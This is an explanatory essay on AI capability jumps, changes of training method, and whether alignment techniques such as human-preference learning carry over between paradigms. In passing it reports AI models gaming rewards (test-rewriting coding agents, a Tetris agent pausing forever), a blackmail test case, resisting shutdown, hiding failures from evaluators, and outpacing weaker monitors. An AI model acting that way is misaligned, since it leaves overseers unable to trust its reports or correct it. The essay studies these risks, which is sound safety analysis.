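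He also argues that skills should generalise further than goals, because many tasks reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking. Training on any of these tasks pushes a system towards those habits. But the habits serve almost any goal equally well, and nothing comparable pushes a system towards the goal its developers intended. A capable system with some other goal also has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't achieve that goal if it is switched off.

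Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI follows instructions, lets designated characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly. Its developers conclude that alignment was easy. Then its abilities increase rapidly, and the training that made it accept shutdown fails, while the training that stopped it from assuming bad situations were unlikely still works because it helps the AI think accurately.

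In the simple model of failure rates, d (the step in capability) and L (how much the failure rate can change per unit of capability) are both large here. If only d were large, alignment might still hold after the step. If only L were large, developers might see alignment fail while systems were still weak enough to correct, as in Anthropic's blackmail case.

Some critics dispute the analogy with human evolution. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that humanity's leap had causes specific to evolution. Soares mentions a similar reply, that humans pulled ahead because they invented culture, and that nothing that grows up inside an existing culture can make the same leap. Language models learn from a huge written record of human culture, so they may already have gained much of that benefit. This weakens the reason to expect a leap, but it doesn't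 show that goals generalise as well as skills do.

Shah and colleagues consider the more general possibility that AI will cross a threshold, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once. They find this the most compelling argument for a future jump, but answer that other fields also have thresholds and sudden progress in them is rare. In language models, writing out reasoning began to help only above a certain scale, but average performance with the technique rose smoothly. This is some evidence against a leap across all skills, but it doesn't show what would happen to alignment if one occurred.

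Others disagree with Soares and hold that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets out both cases and attributes part of the disagreement to how much autonomy each side expects AI to have. People can keep correcting a closely supervised system as its abilities grow, but they have fewer chances to correct one that works and learns alone. The review is mostly pessimistic, though it suggests some approaches that might work.

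The models of 2026 don't settle the matter. Fable 5.2 gained abilities on robot tasks it hadn't trained for, and its alignment scores held up, as an optimist would predict. But Soares said in 2022 that AI would get better at alignment tests before the sharp left turn, and that this would create a false sense of security. He admits that people who doubt his view now are likely to keep doubting it until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI reaching certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but he can't specify those levels in advance. Good test scores are therefore only weak evidence against his theory, and they don't support it either.

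In a follow-up post, Soares reviewed current research proposals and argued that the field was neglecting this problem. His criticism applies most directly to work that checks alignment only on models from before the turn. Research on why some kinds of training generalise further than others is closer to what he asks for, but so far its evidence also comes from those models.

### What developers have to redo

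After a sudden gain, developers first lose confidence in their earlier test results. This can happen during the development of a single model. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability was close to GPT-5.5's, from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Some people had compared the early version with GPT-5.5 and reasonably concluded that the fuss was unjustified. METR, by contrast, received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Test results apply to the version that testers used, even when a later version has nearly the same name.

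Tests may also stop being informative. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on two established hacking benchmarks, so they no longer measured how far ahead it was. Researchers could see the gap only on newer, harder benchmarks. AISI has been building progressively harder tests since 2023 for this reason. Behavioural testing remains possible after a jump in capability, but only if someone has written a test that the new model can fail.

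A single release can use up a safety margin. Suppose a company thinks its safeguards are adequate for six months of normal progress beyond its last tested model, and it finishes the next model after two months. If progress is on trend, four months of margin remain. If the new model is seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview was in building exploits, it is three months past the limit. Epoch AI's confidence interval for that lead would put the model anywhere from one month inside the limit to nine months past it. The company would need new tests to find out where the model falls.

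Capability thresholds fail in a similar way. A developer who promises to have a safeguard in place when a model reaches a certain level of capability has to forecast when that will happen, or the safeguard won't be ready. A large enough jump could take a model past several thresholds at once. The developer could still keep the model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but that offers little protection from a misaligned model that can break out of the systems it runs on.

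Because the methods haven't changed, existing alignment techniques still apply to the new model. Filters and monitors built for its predecessor will probably still run, although a monitor that relies on a much weaker model may assess the new model's behaviour poorly. Developers can retest how well each technique works and retrain where they find problems.

The techniques would be less useful in Soares's scenario, because a model that wants to avoid correction might hide its failures from the new tests or behave well only until retraining ended. Developers could still run the techniques, but a good result would no longer be strong evidence that they had worked.

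## New methods with gradual capability growth

In 2019, some of the most impressive AI systems were agents that learned to play games by trial and error. Within a few years, researchers had shifted their attention to language models. They still disagree about how much that change mattered for alignment, partly because they mean different things by "continuous".

### From MuZero to language models

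*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) described MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead using three parts. The first turns an observation, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a hidden state, which is a large set of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and estimates which moves are promising and how well the game will turn out. MuZero uses all three to search through possible futures, running 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then favours the moves that the search explored most.

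MuZero learned without being given the rules of the games, yet it matched AlphaZero, a superhuman predecessor that had the rules, at chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat the previous best agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. Its behaviour came entirely from rewards such as points scored or games won. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained its hidden states only to predict rewards, good moves and results, so the states didn't have to mean anything to a person.

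A language model gets most of its abilities from predicting human text. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) stresses how odd this is. If the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the model output "a" in that context, so an observation of what people do turns directly into behaviour. By contrast, someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns what the queue is for, but joins it only if they want ice cream. A language model copies people without needing a reason to, whereas MuZero had no human behaviour to copy. Byrnes thinks this copying is why developers can so easily get helpful and honest behaviour from a language model.

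Byrnes recalls asking Greenblatt whether the move from MuZero-style agents to language models counted as continuous. Greenblatt said yes, because both are machine-learning techniques. This baffled Byrnes, as did Christiano's 2023 remark that more than ten years had passed with "essentially no changes to the basic paradigm that would be relevant to alignment".

Greenblatt replied that Byrnes hadn't paraphrased him accurately. He had mainly claimed continuity in capability, meaning that the switch had caused no huge break in the measures people care about, such as benchmark scores. If developers returned to something like MuZero, he expected them to use a language model as one of its components, and to build weaker versions before a full AGI. He also expected many alignment techniques to transfer. But he agreed that language models hadn't grown gradually out of MuZero, which had not turned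 out to be very useful for the tasks people cared about.

Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to. Greenblatt accepts that MuZero and language models can be very different for alignment, and notes that a transition can be continuous while the systems on either side of it differ in important ways. Byrnes accepts that the brain-like AI he expects would be a kind of machine learning, but considers that category far too broad for anyone to infer from it whether an alignment technique will work. A reader suggested that they stop using the word "continuous", and Greenblatt thought this was a good approach.

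Greenblatt's claim about benchmarks is hard to test on this example because the same benchmarks rarely applied to both kinds of system. MuZero could play Go but couldn't answer an exam question. The two kinds of system also overlapped in time, as OpenAI researchers were already training the language model GPT-2 on human preferences in September 2019, two months before the MuZero paper appeared. Language benchmarks would therefore show no break at the switch even if the two methods had nothing in common, since earlier language models had set the trend.

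A fairer check uses one test across many changes of method. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to match a 2012 result in image recognition has since fallen by a factor of about three each year. The paper attributes such gains largely to many small improvements rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. This supports Greenblatt's view, although recognising images is a narrow skill.

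### Learning from human preferences on games and robots

The switch also provides a rough natural experiment on whether alignment techniques carry over to a new paradigm, because researchers developed techniques for the older agents without knowing that language models would become dominant.

In his 2016 essay, Christiano worried that nobody knew how to turn human wishes into a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested a way to do it. A person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices. The agent trains to score highly with the reward model, while people keep comparing clips of its latest behaviour.

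Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the reward model assigns to the two clips. It predicts that the person will choose the first clip with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If the first clip is 2 points ahead, it is 88%. People also make careless mistakes, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers 88% to 84%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices. The person never has to assign points to a behaviour or be able to perform it.

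On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with about 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, agents learned a good deal on most of them but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning, and in one game they never got past the first level. In a racing game, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

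The method also worked for behaviours for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

In one failure particularly relevant to later work, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. This happened when the researchers collected all the feedback at the start of training. The agent was exploiting a reward model that had captured only part of what people wanted. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

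### The same method on language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. People now chose the best of four pieces of text. Unlike a new Atari agent, GPT-2 could already do something useful, and the researchers wanted to avoid ruining it. They therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

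R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score for the answer y to the prompt x, and β sets the size of the penalty. The original model assigns the answer a probability of ρ, and the model in training assigns it a probability of π. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the penalty is 4.6β. Without such a penalty, a model can start producing incoherent text that scores well.

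5,000 comparisons were enough to train the model to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Training it to summarize took 60,000 comparisons, and it learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source. The hired judges preferred these summaries to human-written ones. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some judges looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy, and that the model may have been exploiting this habit.

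A year later the results on summaries were much stronger. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models whose summaries outperformed both human-written ones and those of much larger models that had learned only from examples. The models were trained on Reddit posts but also summarised news articles well.

The method reached general use with InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, which provide far more information than a single choice between two. Finally, the team trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a penalty like the one from 2019.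 The reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard language tests, so the team mixed in some of the original text-prediction training, which reversed most of the decline.

People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models' answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training of the largest model took about 1.6% of the computation used for GPT-3's original training. The models also followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, though the feedback used to train them contained little of either.

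InstructGPT learned to follow instructions better than it learned to avoid harm. When Ouyang and colleagues told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

| Year | System | What people judged | Amount of feedback | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Simulated robots and Atari agents | Pairs of clips, 1–2 seconds each | About 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per game | A learned reward for deep reinforcement learning |
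| 2019 | GPT-2 | Four pieces of text at a time | 5,000 comparisons for style, 60,000 for summaries | A pretrained model and a penalty for moving away from it |
| 2022 | GPT-3 | Rankings of four to nine answers | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | Human-written examples first, and some continued text prediction |

Developers still train models on judgements of their outputs but, in the practice Pachocki described in 2026, the judge is usually another AI.

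### Penalties for side effects

Another line of work from the same period tried to stop agents from causing unnecessary damage. An agent carrying a box across a room shouldn't break a vase, even if its designers forgot to include vases in its reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed subtracting a general penalty for disruption from the agent's reward, based on how many possible situations the agent has put out of reach.

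Let s be the current state of the world, and let s′ be the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. Let R(s; x) measure how easily the agent can get from s to some other state x. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty is proportional to

d(s, s′) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where the sum runs over all N possible states. Suppose there are ten states, and all of them would be reachable if the agent had done nothing. If it pushes a box into a corner and can now reach only four, d is 0.6. If it pushes the box somewhere from which it can still reach nine, d is 0.1. The agent therefore has a reason to take the second route, even if it is slightly longer.

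The researchers tested such penalties in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. The results depended heavily on the choice of s′. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An agent that compares the world with its starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. In another world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. If it compares the result with a world where it had never acted, it may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoided both problems.

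This approach needs much more than human feedback does. The exact version requires a list of every state, a simulator that predicts the result of inaction, and a "do nothing" action that is safe. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that this version is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld, and suggested approximations. A world with only 20 on-off features already has about a million states and a trillion pairs of states to compare. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for an agent driving a car on a winding road, because the car would crash, and the penalty wouldn't count lesser damage the crash would have caused anyway, such as spilled coffee.

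Neither of the two main alignment approaches that Pachocki describes uses a penalty like this, but the original concern is still relevant. In one of the 2018 paper's examples, an agent should remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily, which someone could sensibly ask of a coding agent today. The researchers also examined whether agents would disable their own off switch, and Anthropic's blackmail dilemmas test something similar in language models.

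### Why one technique carried over

Preference learning carried over because it requires only that people can compare a system's behaviours and that training can change them, whether those behaviours are backflips or paragraphs. The side-effect penalty depends on a formal description of the agent's environment, which researchers had for gridworlds but not for the situations where people use language models.

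Researchers couldn't easily have predicted this. Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked on both the 2017 preference paper and the 2018 penalty paper. Krakovna and colleagues expected a built-in penalty to prevent side effects more reliably than human feedback would. They may still be right, since a technique can become standard because it is easy to apply, even if another works better.

Byrnes would object that preference learning now plays a different role, though the name is the same. The agents of 2017 started with random movements, so feedback had to build their behaviour from scratch. A language model has already learned a vast range of behaviour from text prediction, and feedback makes some of it more common. He calls this "a gentle thumb on the scale", and the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps it gentle. He doesn't think the method would work on powerful brain-like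 AI, because gentle training would leave it unable to do anything useful, while strong training might teach it to avoid getting caught rather than to behave well.

The 2017 results show that human preferences can be used to train behaviour from scratch, at least in simple games, so the technique could still be applied if researchers returned to agents like MuZero. But they also show an agent exploiting an incomplete reward model, which was harmless mainly because the agent could only play Pong. So although the technique carried over from game-playing agents to language models, it isn't guaranteed to carry over in the other direction.

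Greenblatt also expects interpretability and control to transfer, but there is less evidence about them. Researchers have tried to interpret the older kind of agent too. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), for example, studies MuZero's learned model. This suggests that interpretability research can cover both kinds of system, but not that a tool built for one will work on the other. This history provides even less evidence about control, because an agent confined to a board game can't do much damage.

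One success and one apparent failure can't establish a rule, especially since preference learning is an obvious example to choose in hindsight. It may also have carried over partly because its inventors kept working on it. Christiano was an author of the 2017, 2019 and 2022 papers. Each step required new work, and getting from Atari to InstructGPT took five years. If AI research accelerated sharply, developers might have to adapt their techniques to a new method much faster, even if capability never jumped relative to inputs.

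### The shift to reasoning models

A smaller change of method began in late 2024, when developers started to train language models much more heavily by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The resulting reasoning models were still transformers that had learned from human text. Reinforcement learning had added very little to the computation used to train InstructGPT, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often consist of artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have now started to match and overtake general text prediction in the computation they use.

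Byrnes gives a partly made-up example of how much each stage contributes, in which a model has to prove a difficult theorem.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Improvement over the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | 10^−50 | |
| Text prediction | 0.1% | 10^47-fold |
| Training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 10-fold |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% | 30-fold |

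Almost all the improvement comes from text prediction, which is why Byrnes regarded the language models of 2025 as still mostly imitators. But a user would notice the last stage of training most, because it turns a model that almost always fails into one that often succeeds. A modest change to training can therefore look dramatic on a benchmark.

The overall capability trend is consistent with acceleration. Genewein and colleagues think recent benchmark results suggest that capability has been growing faster than linearly over time. The trend Epoch AI measured in its index starts in September 2024, around when the first reasoning models appeared, so we can't tell from it whether progress was slower before. Developers also greatly increased the computation they used for reinforcement learning, so faster progress per year isn't evidence that capability jumped relative to inputs.

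The effect on alignment is more disputed. Byrnes argues that text prediction leaves a model with some behaviour that is nice and stays nice, a little that is nice only until it has a chance to betray people, and a lot that is incoherent or unhelpful. Training on feedback removes the third kind, but people can't tell the first two apart, so both grow in proportion. Hypothetical shares of 40%, 2% and 58% would become about 95%, 5% and 0%. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards success by any means, which Byrnes expects to favour the dangerous kind. He based this expectation partly on theory and partly on users' reports that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones.

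Later evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 often tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks, but misbehaviour in Anthropic's test dilemmas fell during reinforcement learning. The outcome probably depends on what the training rewards. Byrnes himself notes that bugs in some early training tasks let models succeed by cheating, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI admitted this mistake. He expected developers to fix the bugs, but wasn't sure they could fully remove the underlying pressure.

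This kind of cheating was new to most chatbot users but familiar from game-playing agents. One such agent paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. A coding model does the equivalent when it replaces its program's tests with code that always reports success. Byrnes complains that worrying about such loopholes became unfashionable after ChatGPT, because language models usually did what people meant. The old findings became relevant again once reinforcement learning made up more of training. Alignment work that seems tied to an abandoned method may therefore be worth keeping in case developers bring part of that method back.

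Developers also gained a way to read much of a model's thinking, because reasoning models write it out. Researchers could hardly have perfected this technique in advance on game-playing agents, which produced nothing comparable. Monitorability declined with GPT-6 Astra, so the technique may not last. Techniques that relied only on a model's outputs, such as training on feedback and behavioural testing, remained usable throughout the shift.

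### Candidate successors

In late 2026 the standard system was still a transformer whose parameters stay fixed after training, and the main proposed successors were still research directions. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the standard system isn't enough for human-level AGI. They class continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it, as an evolution of current methods, and say that a large research community is working on it with leading models. Replacing text prediction with reinforcement learning from the start, or building in an explicit world model (an internal simulation of how an environment behaves), might be a real paradigm change, but they consider such changes almost impossible to forecast. The boundary is blurry, because they also list learned world models, such as MuZero's, among the ways to extend current systems. Part of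 the 2019 approach could therefore return inside a system built around a language model, much as Greenblatt expects. Even continual learning, which they class as the less radical change, could make oversight much harder. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. A supervisor that hadn't learned the same things couldn't judge one of the AI's decisions in isolation, and might have to redo most of the project to check it.

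## Does a change of methods make a capability jump more likely?

New methods and sudden gains in capability can each occur without the other, but new methods could still make sudden gains more likely. Steven Byrnes expects the next major change of method to bring an enormous jump, while Ryan Greenblatt thinks a jump is possible but unlikely.

### Why Byrnes expects a jump

*Foom & Doom 1* argues from the human brain that a fairly simple and very general learning algorithm exists, and that nobody has discovered it yet. Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random. The same brain design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with survival on the African savannah. The instructions for building the brain also have to fit in a fairly small genome.

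Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this kind would need about one gaming graphics card, both to train and to run. He puts the training computation at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. One reply to his essay estimates that a human brain does roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and that this much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000.

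Byrnes also guesses that only 0–30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive system from superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes's guess is so low because he thinks brain-like AI wouldn't imitate people. Language models become useful early because they start from what people have written. Brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in Go, and by the time it could do anything that language models can't, its developers would already have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could then add neurons, run the system faster or make copies.

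He argues that anyone who expects slower growth has to name a bottleneck that allows impressive results but prevents superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. He expects the whole rise to take between zero and two years, and it might happen within a single training run. AI wouldn't need to improve itself for this to happen.

The brain is good evidence that a powerful learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence for the figure of 0–30 person-years, because it doesn't show how useful an incomplete version of the algorithm would be.

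### What this would mean for testing and oversight

If Byrnes is right, developers would have very little time to test anything similar to the dangerous system. He expects superintelligence to arrive before they release the new kind of AI, so users would have no chance to discover its faults. Developers might not even have used it much themselves by then. Because training would be cheap, they would feel little pressure to earn money from an early version, and their engineers would do better to improve the current model than to prepare it for release.

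Test results would also go out of date quickly. The system would keep learning, so it might fail to understand something during a test and work it out afterwards.

Developers couldn't rely on the new AI to help align itself either. Byrnes expects that once it was good enough to contribute to alignment research, it would find inventing superintelligence much easier. Governments also wouldn't gain much from monitoring large data centres, because tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, he imagines with something like ten H100s, a common data-centre chip, for a couple of weeks. A group with a big lead and excellent secrecy could slow down to test in small steps, but he thinks this would gain months rather than years.

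He therefore wants researchers to develop alignment methods and safe test environments while the new kind of AI still looks irrelevant. He studies the brain because it already exists and he expects the next paradigm to resemble it. If the next paradigm doesn't resemble the brain, that work may be less useful. Greenblatt thinks brain-like AGI is less than 50% likely even if AGI turns out to be very different from language models.

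### Which of the 2025 premises later results have overtaken

Byrnes's June 2025 claim that imitation gives language models a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge is no longer tenable if taken literally. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI had solved the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the share of zeros known to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%.

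Three months later it succeeded. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had released a full proof found with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

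Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as one of his examples when answering the objection that someone would already have found a far better learning algorithm if one existed. He pointed out that a million-dollar prize hadn't produced a proof of the hypothesis, and suggested that the problem might just be hard. The eventual proof supports his reply, since a solution existed that people had failed to find for 167 years. But this proof and the two earlier results undermine his prediction that language models would remain ordinary productivity tools, like code editors. METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 also undermines that prediction.

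Byrnes had already softened his position by then. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he said that current language models were more powerful than he would have guessed if forced to. He also regretted predicting a "plateau". Chess engines keep getting better at chess, and language models might likewise keep improving at some things while always lacking others.

He still thinks language models can't keep building new concepts on top of other new concepts. Most of what they know is in their weights, but they hold new knowledge mainly in the text they are working with. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world but no new training data. People in a similar position invented language, science and the world economy, but he doubts the models would. The mathematical results don't settle this, because the models started with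 everything mathematicians had already written. This proposed limit is much narrower than being confined to existing human knowledge, and it is hard to test.

Stronger language models would also make the jump smaller. If they already match good human researchers when brain-like AI appears, the new AI will be less of an advance over the best existing AI. Stronger language models might also shorten the warning, because few people will pay attention to the new method until it does something language models can't.

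### How much refinement a new method needs

In July 2026, Byrnes added a note to his essay saying that the speed of takeoff also depends on how much work it takes to make a new method efficient. If it takes thousands of person-years, the method's capability should rise gradually. Greenblatt expects something like this, which is his answer to Byrnes's challenge to name a bottleneck. Early versions might be 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, and he thinks closing that gap will take a while.

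The history of language models seemed to support Greenblatt. By one estimate, better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran small experiments on the main innovations and could explain less than a factor of 10. They estimated that other innovations added less than another factor of 10. Together these explain less than a factor of 100, leaving a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

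In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes draws on their work to argue that most of the rest came from switching from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so estimates of this kind can record progress in years when developers trained bigger transformers without improving the algorithm. He thinks other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year.

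As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000, so training has become about 600 times cheaper. He suggests one plausible breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes takes this history as modest support for a sudden takeoff, because people seem to get close to a given method's best efficiency fairly quickly. He says that he has no experience training language models and that the analogy isn't strong evidence either way.

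His account also suggests that a change of method can matter more than years of refinement. The transformer showed its full advantage only after developers had built much larger computers. The next method might not face that delay. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* notes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which companies have now done. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements helped more at larger scales, and treats this as weak evidence against using past algorithmic progress to predict future progress.

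Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method is twice as efficient as the old one in a training run of 10^21 operations, and that its advantage triples with every tenfold increase in computation. In a run of 10^26 operations, the advantage is

2 × 3^5 = 486

Developers who had to start small and increase computation fourfold each year would need about eight years to get there, and the gain would look gradual. A company that already had enough chips could do it in one step. Capability would jump as though computation had risen 486-fold, without any new hardware. The company would probably try some intermediate sizes first, which might reveal the trend, but only weeks or months in advance. This could happen even if the new method didn't resemble the brain.

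### The case for a gradual arrival

In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt expects poor versions of a new method to come before good ones, with developers using a huge amount of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much bigger cluster would train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He adds that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took many years to develop.

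He also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimates that every tenfold increase in computation moved such systems up by 2–4 standard deviations of human skill. Going from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, 7.5 above, would then take 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI that is about as good as the best people, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same climb of 5.5 standard deviations would require

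10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000

times as much computation. This would take more than seven years if computation grew fourfold annually. But it could be much quicker if the new method started on a few chips, and Greenblatt acknowledges that developers could use the data centres they had built for language models.

Another reply to Byrnes points out that evolution proceeds by small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain's algorithm may therefore consist of many separate innovations, perhaps 20. Developers who found only some of them might have a weak or very expensive AGI and need a long time to find the rest. Someone else answered that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but a person copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

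Byrnes accepts that early versions will be poor. He claims only that, until the work is nearly finished, they won't do anything impressive that language models can't do. This makes his theory difficult to check in advance, because both he and his critics expect the first versions to be unimpressive.

Greenblatt's expectation matches Christiano's argument in *Takeoff speeds*. The leap from chimpanzees to humans is the obvious counterexample, but Christiano thought it was a poor guide to AI because evolution wasn't selecting for general usefulness, whereas AI developers are aiming for it.

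Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online. Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have even 10% of the impact. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes didn't fly at a fifth of the speed. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech", but they have nothing like 10% of humans' effect on the world.

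Some of these examples weaken the link between new methods and capability jumps. On Yudkowsky's account, humans and AlphaGo were both far more capable than their predecessors, though only a small change separated them. If they are good precedents for AI, keeping today's methods offers little protection against a jump.

Byrnes associates Christiano with the objection that somebody would already have found a much more powerful paradigm if one existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in very profitable technologies. But they do happen, as with wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin.

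The research group AI Impacts examined 37 historical trends to find out how often technology progresses in jumps. It found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and another 53 that were smaller or less clear. Some of the ten, such as the first nuclear weapons, involved a new method. Others, such as the steamship *Great Eastern*, were mainly much larger versions of an existing design.

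The group looked at many of the trends because someone suspected a jump, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole than in its sample. It also measured jumps in years of progress, so an unusually large investment could look like a jump even if the result was proportional to the inputs.

In its safety plan, Google DeepMind argues for continuity on the grounds that jumps are rare, but concedes that this base rate may not apply to a large paradigm shift. The concession is significant because jumps could be rare across all innovations but common among major changes of method. Finding out would require counting the major changes that caused no jump as well as those that did.

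### A rough calculation

Greenblatt's 2025 estimates show how much the link could matter. If AGI arrives before 2035, he gives a 65% chance that language models will basically scale to it, which leaves 35% for some other method. He also gives a 10% chance that a paradigm shift or another large algorithmic advance will cause a jump before AI can fully automate AI research. He counts a jump as a gain worth at least two years of overall AI progress, perhaps equivalent to a 400-fold increase in effective compute.

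Let s be the share of the 10% that falls in cases where methods change. The chance of a jump, given a change of method, is then

s × 10% / 35%

| Share of jumps that come with a change of method | Chance of a jump if methods change | Chance of a jump if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (jumps are independent of method changes) | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 14% | 8% |
| 75% | 21% | 4% |
| 100% (every jump requires a change) | 29% | 0% |

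Even in the last row, about 71% of method changes bring no jump. The table is only illustrative because Greenblatt's estimates have different conditions. The 65% is conditional on AGI before 2035, while the 10% covers the period before AI research is fully automated, whenever that happens.

The result also depends heavily on the 65%. Greenblatt said he could change that figure substantially, but found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%. At 90%, a change of method would have only a 10% chance, and if every jump required a change, every change would bring a jump. At 30%, the 29% in the table would fall to 14%.

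He is far more sceptical of a scenario close to the one Byrnes describes. He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group has built powerful AI. This estimate excludes cases where other groups are deliberately holding back. He calls it his current inside view and says his forecast would probably be slightly higher, in deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

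### When faster research brings new methods

Rapid progress could also lead to a change of methods. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have, to estimate a 25% chance that a change as big as the transformer will come within three years. If AI sped up all research by the factor of 1.9 that METR estimated for Anthropic, three years' work would take about 19 months.

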